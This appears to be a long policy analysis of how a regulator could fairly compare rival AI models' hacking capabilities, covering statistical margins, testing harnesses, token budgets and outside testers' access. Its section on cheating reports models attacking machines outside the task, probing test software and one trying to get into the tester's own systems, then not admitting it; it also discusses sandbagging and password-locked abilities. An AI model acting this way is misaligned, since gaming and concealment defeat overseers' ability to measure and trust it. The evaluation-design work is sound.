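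FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) caps the margin at the whole effect of the established drug, because a larger one would let a useless drug pass. It usually expects a smaller margin, which preserves a good part of the effect. The same cap makes sense for AI models. If the reference model succeeds 30% of the time, then under a 30-point margin a model that never succeeds would be judged nearly as dangerous. Earlier trials only estimate a drug's effect, so the fixed-margin method that EMA describes sets the maximum at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that effect. Mythos Preview, the reference model, had 3 successes in 10, which puts the lower end at about 7%. By this standard, its results would not justify even a ten-point margin.

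The margin also has to be set before the data are collected, because a regulator who picked it afterwards could choose the verdict. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether a system built on a simpler model matched Claude Opus 4.6 across 635 rules. The system matched it with a margin of seven points but not with the five points fixed in advance, so the study reported only near-parity.

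### Which test fits the regulator's question

A regulator deciding whether to extend a pause to a rival needs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the rival's model is at least nearly as dangerous as the reference model. An equivalence test would be a mistake, since a model that scored 30 points higher than the reference model would fail it and might be left out of the pause.

However, the non-inferiority test comes from drug trials, where the burden of proof falls differently. A drug that fails the test generally stays off the market, which protects patients while doubt remains, but a model that fails it would stay on the market. If a regulator used the test unchanged, it would have at most a 5% chance of wrongly binding a developer, with no limit on its chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model.

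The regulator can instead presume that the rival is within the margin, $\Delta \ge -\varepsilon$, and clear the rival only when the data reject this. A single 90% interval is enough to test both assumptions, with three possible results.

| 90% interval for the rival's rate minus the reference model's | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|
| Entirely above $-\varepsilon$ | The rival is at least nearly as capable |
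| Entirely below $-\varepsilon$ | The rival falls short by more than the margin |
| Contains $-\varepsilon$ | Neither, so a default set in advance applies |

With a ten-point margin, Kimi K3 falls short of the American model that finished 7 of 10 runs, since even the favourable end of its interval is more than 20 points behind. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview are in the bottom row. If wrongly clearing a developer is much the worse error, a developer in that row should stay bound by default until more runs settle the matter.

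Developers could fairly object that this puts the burden of proof on them. But the weaker the rival model is relative to the reference model, the fewer runs the proof takes. If the reference model succeeds 60% of the time and the rival 10%, about 13 runs of each should usually be enough to show that the rival's success rate is more than ten points lower.

### What a ten-point margin costs

The number of runs depends on the margin, the success rates and the errors the regulator will accept. If the two models are in truth equally good, with success rate $p$, each needs about

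$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. The value 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting it when it is real. For a reference model that succeeds 30% of the time and a margin of ten points, $n$ is $6.18 \times 0.42 / 0.01$, or 260. At the $85 or so a run that AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on a cyber range, that costs about $22,000 per model.

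| Margin | Runs of each model | Cost per model at $85 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 65 | $5,500 |
| 15 points | 116 | $9,900 |
| 10 points | 260 | $22,100 |
| 5 points | 1,039 | $88,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. Stricter standards also increase it. Drug regulators normally allow a 2.5% one-sided chance of error, and meeting that standard would take 330 runs of each model. A full equivalence test at the original 5% would take 360. The assumption that the models are equally good matters even more. If the rival is actually five points worse, showing that it is within ten points takes about 980 runs of each.

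Prices also vary by model. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* discusses an early estimate of $12,500 for one attempt by Mythos Preview. At that price, 260 runs would cost $3.25 million. Crosley points out that the estimate is a ceiling because it prices every token at the higher rate for text the model writes. Shorter hacking tasks are far cheaper, and AISI paid an average of about $10 a run for those with a limit of 50 million tokens. Even the middle of this range is small compared with what a pause would cost a leading developer, so the expense of testing is a poor reason to decide the matter on ten runs.

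Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number needed, because the calculation then depends on how often the models disagree. Singh's *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) studied AI models and their compressed copies. Showing that a copy was within two points of the original on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, would typically take 2,164 questions if the results were matched question by question and 7,727 if they were not. Rival companies' models probably disagree more than a model and its copy do. If they disagreed on one task in five, showing that they were within ten points of each other would take about 124 shared tasks. The hacking suite that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) took from AISI has 71 tasks, enough for a margin of about 13 points at the same rate of disagreement.

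A tester can also stop early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise or stable. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the planned runs by between 57% and 97%, but those plans were generous and covered many tasks, some of which needed few repeats. A comparison that needs 260 runs of one range would save a smaller share, unless one model is far ahead. Checking the results repeatedly also raises the chance of stopping on lucky results, so a regulator would have to write the stopping rule beforehand and allow for the repeated checks.

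### What more runs cannot fix

Repeating The Last Ones 260 times would show precisely how often each model defeats one network that AISI built. McFadyen and colleagues therefore count the range as a single task. A rival's model might do badly on it because of one awkward step but do well on most other networks, and more runs would only make the misleading result look more certain.

Spreading the runs over several networks helps, but runs on the same network tend to succeed or fail together. If $m$ runs share a network and their results have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ runs carry about as much information as

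$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 13 networks, 20 runs on each and a correlation of 0.3, the 260 runs are worth about 39. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts the non-inferiority test to grouped data of this kind, but *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) cautions that resampling methods cannot make up for having very few groups. AISI had two ranges in the spring of 2026.

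More runs do not help with a *saturated* test either, meaning one that is too easy to separate the best models, as AISI's shorter hacking tasks had become. AISI normally estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, but without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate that length. The cap made a difference measurable again by limiting the models' performance. Zero Energy was also saturated on its first published use, when both Astra models solved it in every completed run.

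Such a test lacks what drug regulators call *assay sensitivity*, a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. The EMA stresses that without it, two treatments look more alike than they are. Sloppy work usually hurts a company trying to show that one drug is better, because it hides the effect, but it can help a company trying to show that two drugs are similar. FDA rules have stated since 1985 that similar results may mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. Likewise, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed on Cooling Tower in April, but that was no reason to think they were equally good at attacking industrial equipment. Saturation matters less when the question is whether a model has crossed the threshold. If solving every task already puts a model over it, it doesn't matter which of two models would do better on harder tasks.

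Models with equal total scores can also have different abilities. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had the same accuracy, and in 128 of them the two answered different questions correctly. Scoring choices can also affect results more than differences between models do. In one small experiment, Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from a model's text, and the model's measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23% to 57%.

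Solutions to public challenges may have been in a model's training data, which would raise its score, and this is more likely for a rival trained a few months later. Testers can address this by writing private tasks. When US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, 32 of the British institute's 47 hacking challenges were private. On a separate public set of 40, o1 solved 45% within ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. The institutes still wrote that their report could not reliably compare the models' capabilities, partly because the harness might suit some models better than others. Their error bars did not account for this, and more runs would not have revealed it.

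### Models that cheat

A model can also be scored as successful without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal by an action that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. Every model in the study tried to cheat, although AISI had not prompted any of them to. In one task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

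AISI used another AI model to read the records of each run and count attempts to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 made an attempt in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 in between. These figures are minimums, since the monitoring model may miss cases. When asked, the tested models did not reliably admit to what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it.

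AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no attempt to cheat has succeeded in the results it reports. But models attempt to cheat at different rates, which could affect a comparison. The rates for GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview differ by six points, more than half of a ten-point margin. If some of those attempts succeeded unnoticed, they could decide a close case.

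A regulator also has to choose how to score runs in which it catches a model cheating. It could count them as failures, discard them or run them again, and each choice may give a different success rate. Counting them as failures seems natural for a mathematics exam, but in a hacking test it could hide the ability the regulator is looking for, because breaking into the testing software takes hacking skill. EMA faces a similar problem when patients switch drugs in the middle of a trial, and expects the company to plan for such cases in its protocol. An AI tester could also plan for cheating in its protocol, and report forbidden break-ins separately as evidence of whether the model has crossed the threshold.

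### Basing the margin on harm

A ten-point margin is arbitrary for cyber-attacks. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends basing a margin on practical importance. Doctors evaluating a drug can ask how many additional treatment failures would be acceptable. A regulator could similarly ask how much harder an attacker's job would be with the rival model than with the reference model.

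Cost is one way to measure that. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, proposes expected cost per success, which is the price of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. Irregular considers this measure especially relevant to attackers with little money who go after many targets and do not need to succeed every time. At $85 a run and a 30% success rate, each success costs about $283. A rival model with a 20% success rate would be cheaper for an attacker if it cost $46 a run, as GLM-5.2 did, because each success would cost $230.

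A regulator could then call a model "nearly as dangerous" if it gives an attacker the same result for at most twice the money. If both models have the same price per run, the second must succeed at least half as often as the reference model. For a reference model that succeeds 30% of the time, the margin is 15 points, and 116 runs of each model would be enough. For one that succeeds 60% of the time, the margin is 30 points, and about 33 runs of each would be enough. Like FDA's smaller margin, this one requires the second model to preserve a share of the reference model's effect, so a model that always fails can never qualify.

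Very cheap models are harder to judge this way. At the $1.19 a run that AISI reported for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that succeeds once in about 240 attempts would match the $283 figure, but ten test runs would almost certainly all fail. Cost is also the wrong measure when an attacker has only one chance, such as when a failed attempt would alert security staff at a hospital or power company. The success rate of a single attempt then matters more, and the ranges without defenders do not measure it well. The regulator therefore has to decide which attackers and targets the rule covers before it can set how many points apart two models may be and still count as having the same capability.

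## How much does the result depend on who does the testing?

Two competent teams can give the same model the same tasks and report very different scores. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got Claude Sonnet 3.6 to score 0.51. Anthropic, which built the model, got only 0.21 from it, and 0.24 from its successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The difference between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so some of the difference may not be due to METR's skill. But a regulator who had only METR's score for the older model and Anthropic's for the newer one would have thought that Anthropic's models were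 getting worse.

Meta had a similar problem with cyber-attack tests. It took low scores as evidence that its model was not dangerous, but other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. According to AI Lab Watch, the model did lack dangerous cyber-attack ability, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its evidence did not support it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about one testing configuration if it does not describe the elicitation.

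### What each part of elicitation adds

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares the gain from good elicitation to that from training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power. Several techniques contribute to the gain from elicitation, and how well each works varies by model.

The easiest way to get better results from a model is to improve the prompt, for example by asking the model to plan or to split the task into parts. The same prompt can help one company's model and hurt another's. Asking a model to reason step by step usually improves its answers, but Google's PaLM often did worse with such prompts than without them, according to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* A tester who gave every model the same step-by-step prompt would have underrated PaLM.

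The harness also affects the score, partly by controlling how much of its earlier work the model can see. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and another, *compaction*, that replaces old messages with a summary. The score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

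ARC Prize, which runs the test, later compared two harnesses itself in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and summarising. The amount of reasoning the testers asked for also mattered less on the second harness. Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness but never fell below 96.7% on the other, even with the reasoning setting at "none".

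*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from programming tests. The table adds three of them to the two ARC results.

| Model | Test | Weaker harness | Stronger harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public puzzles | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private puzzles | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% |
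| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Medium | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% | 46% |

None of these tests measures a dangerous capability, although a long cyber-attack also depends on remembering earlier steps and recovering from errors. A harness with fewer features is sometimes stronger. The software company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to 2.

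Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on a standard harness, while changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. Adding a single search tool put MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

There is also good evidence that the choice of harness can make little difference. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code on 36 AI research and development tasks with three harness settings: a shared one, each developer's own, and an open-source one. On a scale from 0 to 1, no model's best-of-three score moved by more than 0.035, and the models' ranking did not change. This may be because all the harnesses were mature coding tools, whereas some of the large differences in the table come from comparing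 a minimal or general-purpose harness with a more specialised one.

Broader comparisons suggest that the effect varies from test to test. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how closely model rankings from different harnesses agree. The scores ranged from 0.151 on one test to 0.852 on another, where 1 means perfect agreement. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, paired four harnesses with four models and found that the best harness depended on both the model and the test. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found no harness that was best for all ten of its models. So a regulator can check whether a ranking from one harness holds on another, but cannot assume that it will.

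### Attempts, fine-tuning and expert help

A tester can also raise a score by allowing more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts. Both scores are correct, but the first applies to a user who gets one try and the second to a user who can try repeatedly and keep the best result.

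McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer in a single run. Between the first submission and the last, success rose by 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, which contains research-level mathematics problems, and by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions in many subjects. On the exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where the attacker can see whether an exploit works, but less realistic for an open-ended question that only an expert could mark.

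The same applies to separate runs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that parallel attempts had limited benefit because models struggled to identify the correct one. Newer models also tend to gain less from restarting. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did slightly worse when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten shorter runs.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. METR (2024) recommended at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. A developer can fine-tune its own model at any time, but an outside tester needs access that the developer may not give.

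The value of expert help is harder to quantify. An expert may notice that a model gave up early or put a correct answer in the wrong format, and fix the problem in minutes. AISI points out that attackers also differ in how well they write prompts in a specialist field and judge the answers. The METR and Meta cases probably include some of this effect, but neither separates it from better tools or more attempts.

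### Token budgets and the gap between models

In the main study, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested whether small token budgets partly explained low scores. They gave three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models tests of programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They added earlier data on AISI's hacking tasks and The Last Ones, which brought the total to 12 models and seven tests, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took all seven. In the main experiment, every model used the same simple harness with compaction. Each model made five attempts at each task with feedback on its answers and five without, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test.

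| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (programming) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

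The first two gains varied widely between models. Scores on the programming tests rose little because testers already allowed large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a smaller starting budget, performance on programming tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, had levelled off within a tiny budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

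On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further. Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but it was already completing most of the steps.

A low token limit can make a strong model and a weaker one look alike. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 programming tasks, AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A limit therefore stops the longest tasks first, where a stronger model would do better. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 20 million, neither Mythos Preview nor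 Claude Opus 4.6 would have finished it, and a regulator counting completed attacks would have seen no difference between them.

AISI's estimates of progress changed for the same reason. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking tasks that the leading models could complete with 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14 hours. It also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

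An earlier study by AISI and Irregular had pointed to the same conclusion. Both organisations tested models released before and during November 2025 on private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples were too small to give precise success rates, and the study could not fully separate the models' contribution from the harness's.

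Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points in about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. To gain another 5.4 points, the tester would have to allow another 50 million tokens per attempt.

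Extra spending seems to matter less for defence than for hacking. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success rose with the budget on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not improve meaningfully on a test of defensive work.

These comparisons are mostly between newer and older models. A regulator would be comparing rival models of about the same age, and extra effort may raise some of their scores more than others. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of judgements about scientific ideas, Claude models gained the most when the limit rose from 15 messages to 50. Gemini models started strongly but gained less, and GPT models levelled off earlier. One company's model may therefore lead at a low limit and another's at a high one. A low limit can also exaggerate a gap, as critics said of the limit on Kimi K3.

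### Why developers get different results

A developer knows how it trained its model. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, so it knew that the ARC-AGI-3 harness lacked them. OpenAI writes that commercial developers fit their harnesses to each model's features and quirks. METR published baseline agents for testing but expected the labs to have much better ones.

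METR got a higher score from Claude Sonnet 3.6 than Anthropic did, so a developer's inside knowledge does not guarantee the best result. The developer also has to want a high score. OpenAI looked into its ARC-AGI-3 result because 7.8% seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. A low score on a bioweapons test is good news for the developer, so it has less reason to look for a fault in the harness. But a company that sells security software, or wants rules that would bind its competitors, could gain from showing that its model is good at hacking.

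Published reports rarely give outsiders enough information to judge how much the result depends on the tester. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the kind of access they had. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as minimum estimates of what a model can do, and describe how they elicited them.

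A trigger finding may therefore show that one lab tried harder, not that its model is more capable. The ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrate this. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the official harness, well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Sol then reached 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Later, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* announced a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with Strands' own harness. The figures may not all cover the same puzzles, so the exact gaps mean little. But if the test had measured a dangerous capability with a threshold of 35%, OpenAI would have announced a trigger finding, and Anthropic's model would have seemed safe until an outsider put in the same kind of effort.

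AISI itself ran both the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, so extra effort by OpenAI is unlikely to explain Astra's lead over Sol in hacking.

### Ways to make the comparison fair

The simplest design tests every model in the same harness. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends something close to this. It says testers should apply prompting techniques consistently, compare models at similar stages of development, and check whether a low score comes from refusals or *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). ARC Prize also keeps a standard harness. However, the same harness can suit some models better than others. A tester using only ARC Prize's standard harness would have missed more than a third of what GPT-6 Astra could do.

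Using several common harnesses helps with this. In the model that Hardy and colleagues use, the reliability of a ranking approaches the following limit as the number of tasks grows:

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variation from real differences between the models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variation from particular models suiting particular harnesses, and $n_a$ is the number of harnesses. If the two variations are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one harness, however many tasks the tester adds. With four harnesses, the limit is 0.8. In the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, adding any number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

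A regulator could instead use the best harness for each model, which is closer to what a capable attacker would do. But this would bring back the unequal effort that the test was meant to remove. A developer that wants its model cleared might also supply a mediocre harness, and the tester might not notice. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, sees "a potential parity issue" with separate settings but finds them acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. Disclosure is enough for a public leaderboard, because readers can discount a score they distrust. But a regulator has to reach a verdict, so it should also try harnesses from its own staff and from outsiders, and use whichever gives the highest score.

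McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range and reporting the results as curves. The low end of a curve shows what a poorly funded attacker could do, and the high end what a state or a large criminal group could do. If the curves cross, the regulator at least learns that its verdict depends on which attacker it has in mind. But a token is not a standard unit of effort. A full run on The Last Ones cost about 70 times as much with Claude Opus 4.6 as with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so equal token budgets meant very different spending. Plotting scores against cost as well as tokens solves most of this problem, although prices change and a company can subsidise them.

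Another approach is to test the rivals with the method behind the trigger finding. This directly tests whether the finding came from extra effort, because a rival that crosses the threshold under the same method was probably just under-tested before. A result below the threshold is weaker evidence that a rival lacks the capability, because the first lab tuned the method to its own model. In *Beyond Final Scores*, an automated process improved a harness for the model LongCat-2.0. The new harness raised LongCat's average score by 0.12 on the tasks used to develop it and by 0.06 on similar tasks, but raised GPT-5.5's by only 0.03. It brought no clear gain on other kinds of task.

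The most thorough design keeps adding effort to each model until its score stops rising. Some scores may never stop within any affordable budget. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems on four tests kept improving all the way from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though by less and less. A regulator needs a rule for stopping, and McFadyen and colleagues offer one. If $y(B)$ is the score at budget $B$, they measure the growth at the cap as

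$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

and count the score as level when $g$ is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That amounts to a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling. AISI's 71 hacking tasks with five attempts each make 355 attempts, so two late successes would be enough to count a model as still improving. On so few tasks, chance could decide when testing stops.

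A score that levels off can also be misleading, because it may still rise with a kind of effort the tester hasn't tried. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found that ten leading models stopped benefiting from longer runs, but it left out methods that compress the model's history, such as compaction. AISI used compaction and saw no levelling off on its hacking tasks, though compaction may not be the only reason, since the tasks were different. With GPT-6 Astra, a tester who kept raising the reasoning setting on the standard harness would have stopped at 62.7%, when another harness would give almost 100%.

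These designs work better together. A regulator could run the reference model and the rival through several common harnesses and plot both scores against tokens and cost. The reference model would serve as a control. If it no longer shows the dangerous capability on some harness, a rival's failure on that harness is no reason to clear the rival. The testers could next adapt the set-up to each model, spending the same staff time and money on both and asking each developer for its own best harness. They would then compare each model's highest score within a plausible attacker's budget. The highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so they should repeat the runs with the best set-ups before relying on the results.

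### AISI's protocol

AISI has standardised part of this work. In July 2025, its Science of Evaluations team published a protocol for elicitation experiments, written as a checklist with three aims.

The first is scientific rigour. Researchers set a baseline to measure how much a new technique adds, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against data leakage, in which answers from the test get into the material used to develop the prompts or harness. Leakage matters for comparisons because a team that tunes its prompts on the test tasks will report a gain that disappears on new tasks.

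The second aim is to share knowledge within AISI. Teams report results in the same format and record the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. A regulator could use such a record to see whether the testers tried three ideas on a rival's model or thirty.

The third is what AISI calls "elicitation craftsmanship". Researchers find and fix gross failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help. AISI admits that elicitation is "part science, part craft" and that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as evolving norms, which a working group coordinates.

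AISI says it has since added to this approach by testing models at several budgets. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. It is also looking for ways to predict the results of high-budget runs from lower-budget ones.

There is less international guidance on harnesses. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government testing bodies, leaves harness design to other publications, including one from METR. AISI wrote its checklist to make its own experiments reproducible and comparable, not to guarantee equal effort on competing companies' models. Before anyone sees a score, a regulator adopting the checklist would have to set how much staff time, money and help from the developer each model gets.

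## What access would a regulator need, and can it demand it?

Although AISI can decide how much effort its staff put into each model, developers decide which models it receives and what it may do with them. A developer that expects a damaging result has a reason to offer as little access as possible. A regulator therefore needs to know what access to ask for and whether it has the legal power to require it.

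### Three kinds of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an outside tester receives into access to the model, information about it, and time.

Access to the model ranges from *black-box* to *white-box*. A black-box tester sends prompts and reads the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of how the model reaches an answer, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and lets the tester fine-tune the model on chosen data. White-box access lets the tester inspect the whole model, including its *activations* (the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs), and train it further in any way.

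The information covers the training data, the tools and settings of the finished product, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. For each, the developer may hand over full reports and transcripts, or may only confirm something in general terms, as OpenAI did when it assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week to test them.

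Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Errors it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompt it before release, read its reasoning, try versions from earlier in training, and turn off refusals and filters | Topics in the training data, the product's tools, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Mistaking a refusal for inability |
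| AL2 | Fine-tune it, see token probabilities, and control how it picks each token | Tool settings and the methods behind internal tests | Missing an ability that fine-tuning would bring out, and errors from small samples |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter everything inside it | Full test reports and transcripts, the make-up of the training data, the design of the developer's harness | Missing hidden behaviour or sandbagging, and misreading the developer's results |

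Testers get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. Extra time and information can prevent false alarms, because testers can repeat a surprising result and find its cause.

Token probabilities reduce sampling error because the tester can see how likely an answer is instead of asking the same question many times. This helps with short questions but would help much less on a cyber range, where a model takes thousands of steps and each depends on what happened before.

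There is less evidence for AL3 than for the other levels. White-box methods have uncovered hidden behaviour in open models, but no outside tester had tried them on a closed commercial model when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They based the levels on public information, so some companies may privately give testers more access than the levels suggest.

### What a test of rivals needs

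A regulator needs less access to show that a rival's model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. If the public version completes an attack, that shows the capability without any access to the model's internals. If the public version fails, the model may still have the capability, because the cause might be a filter, a poor harness or a lack of fine-tuning.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 adequate for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models with significant jumps in capability. They suggest AL3 when the decision to deploy depends on the test results. Clearing a rival's model during a pause would depend on those results, which suggests a regulator would need AL3.

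A regulator could reasonably start with AL2 and add two pieces of information from AL3. One is the design of the developer's harness, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled once OpenAI switched on settings from its own products. The other is the full set of internal test results, which might show that the developer had already seen the capability. Neither requires the developer to expose the model's weights. The regulator could keep white-box work for cases where it suspects sandbagging.

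Access should also be equal across the models being compared. OpenAI had complete access to Astra when it found that the model had crossed the threshold. If a regulator then tested a Google model at AL1, a lower score might reflect only the difference in access. The regulator would need to retest Astra with the same level of access it had to Google's model, or get more access from Google.

The taxonomy also assumes that a developer has invited the tester. A regulator checking rivals can't rely on an invitation, and it can't ask for a model it doesn't know exists, such as GPT-5.5 in early April 2026. The regulator would need each developer to list its models in training and report large improvements in them.

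### The developers' objections

Developers worry about trade secrets and theft. Someone who sees token probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, and white-box access may let a skilled tester reconstruct some of the model itself. A dishonest tester could also use a version without safeguards to plan a real cyber-attack. Developers must also spend staff time setting up and supervising the access.

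Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Testing rivals makes this problem worse, because a regulator comparing competitors would normally want the same people to test all the models.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage the risks of giving outside testers access with measures used in other industries. Testers can work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, or read sensitive documents in a room on site. Temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and records of what each tester did would add protection. Some technical tools are less ready. Secure enclaves, for example, let people compute on data without seeing it, but still require all the parties to be online at once.

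This answer is convincing for AL2. AI companies have at times offered fine-tuning and token probabilities, so they have already accepted some of the exposure. The objection to white-box access is stronger, because a model that can break into well-protected networks is worth stealing, and a government office may guard it less well than its developer does. How auditors and drug inspectors work is only loosely relevant to that risk.

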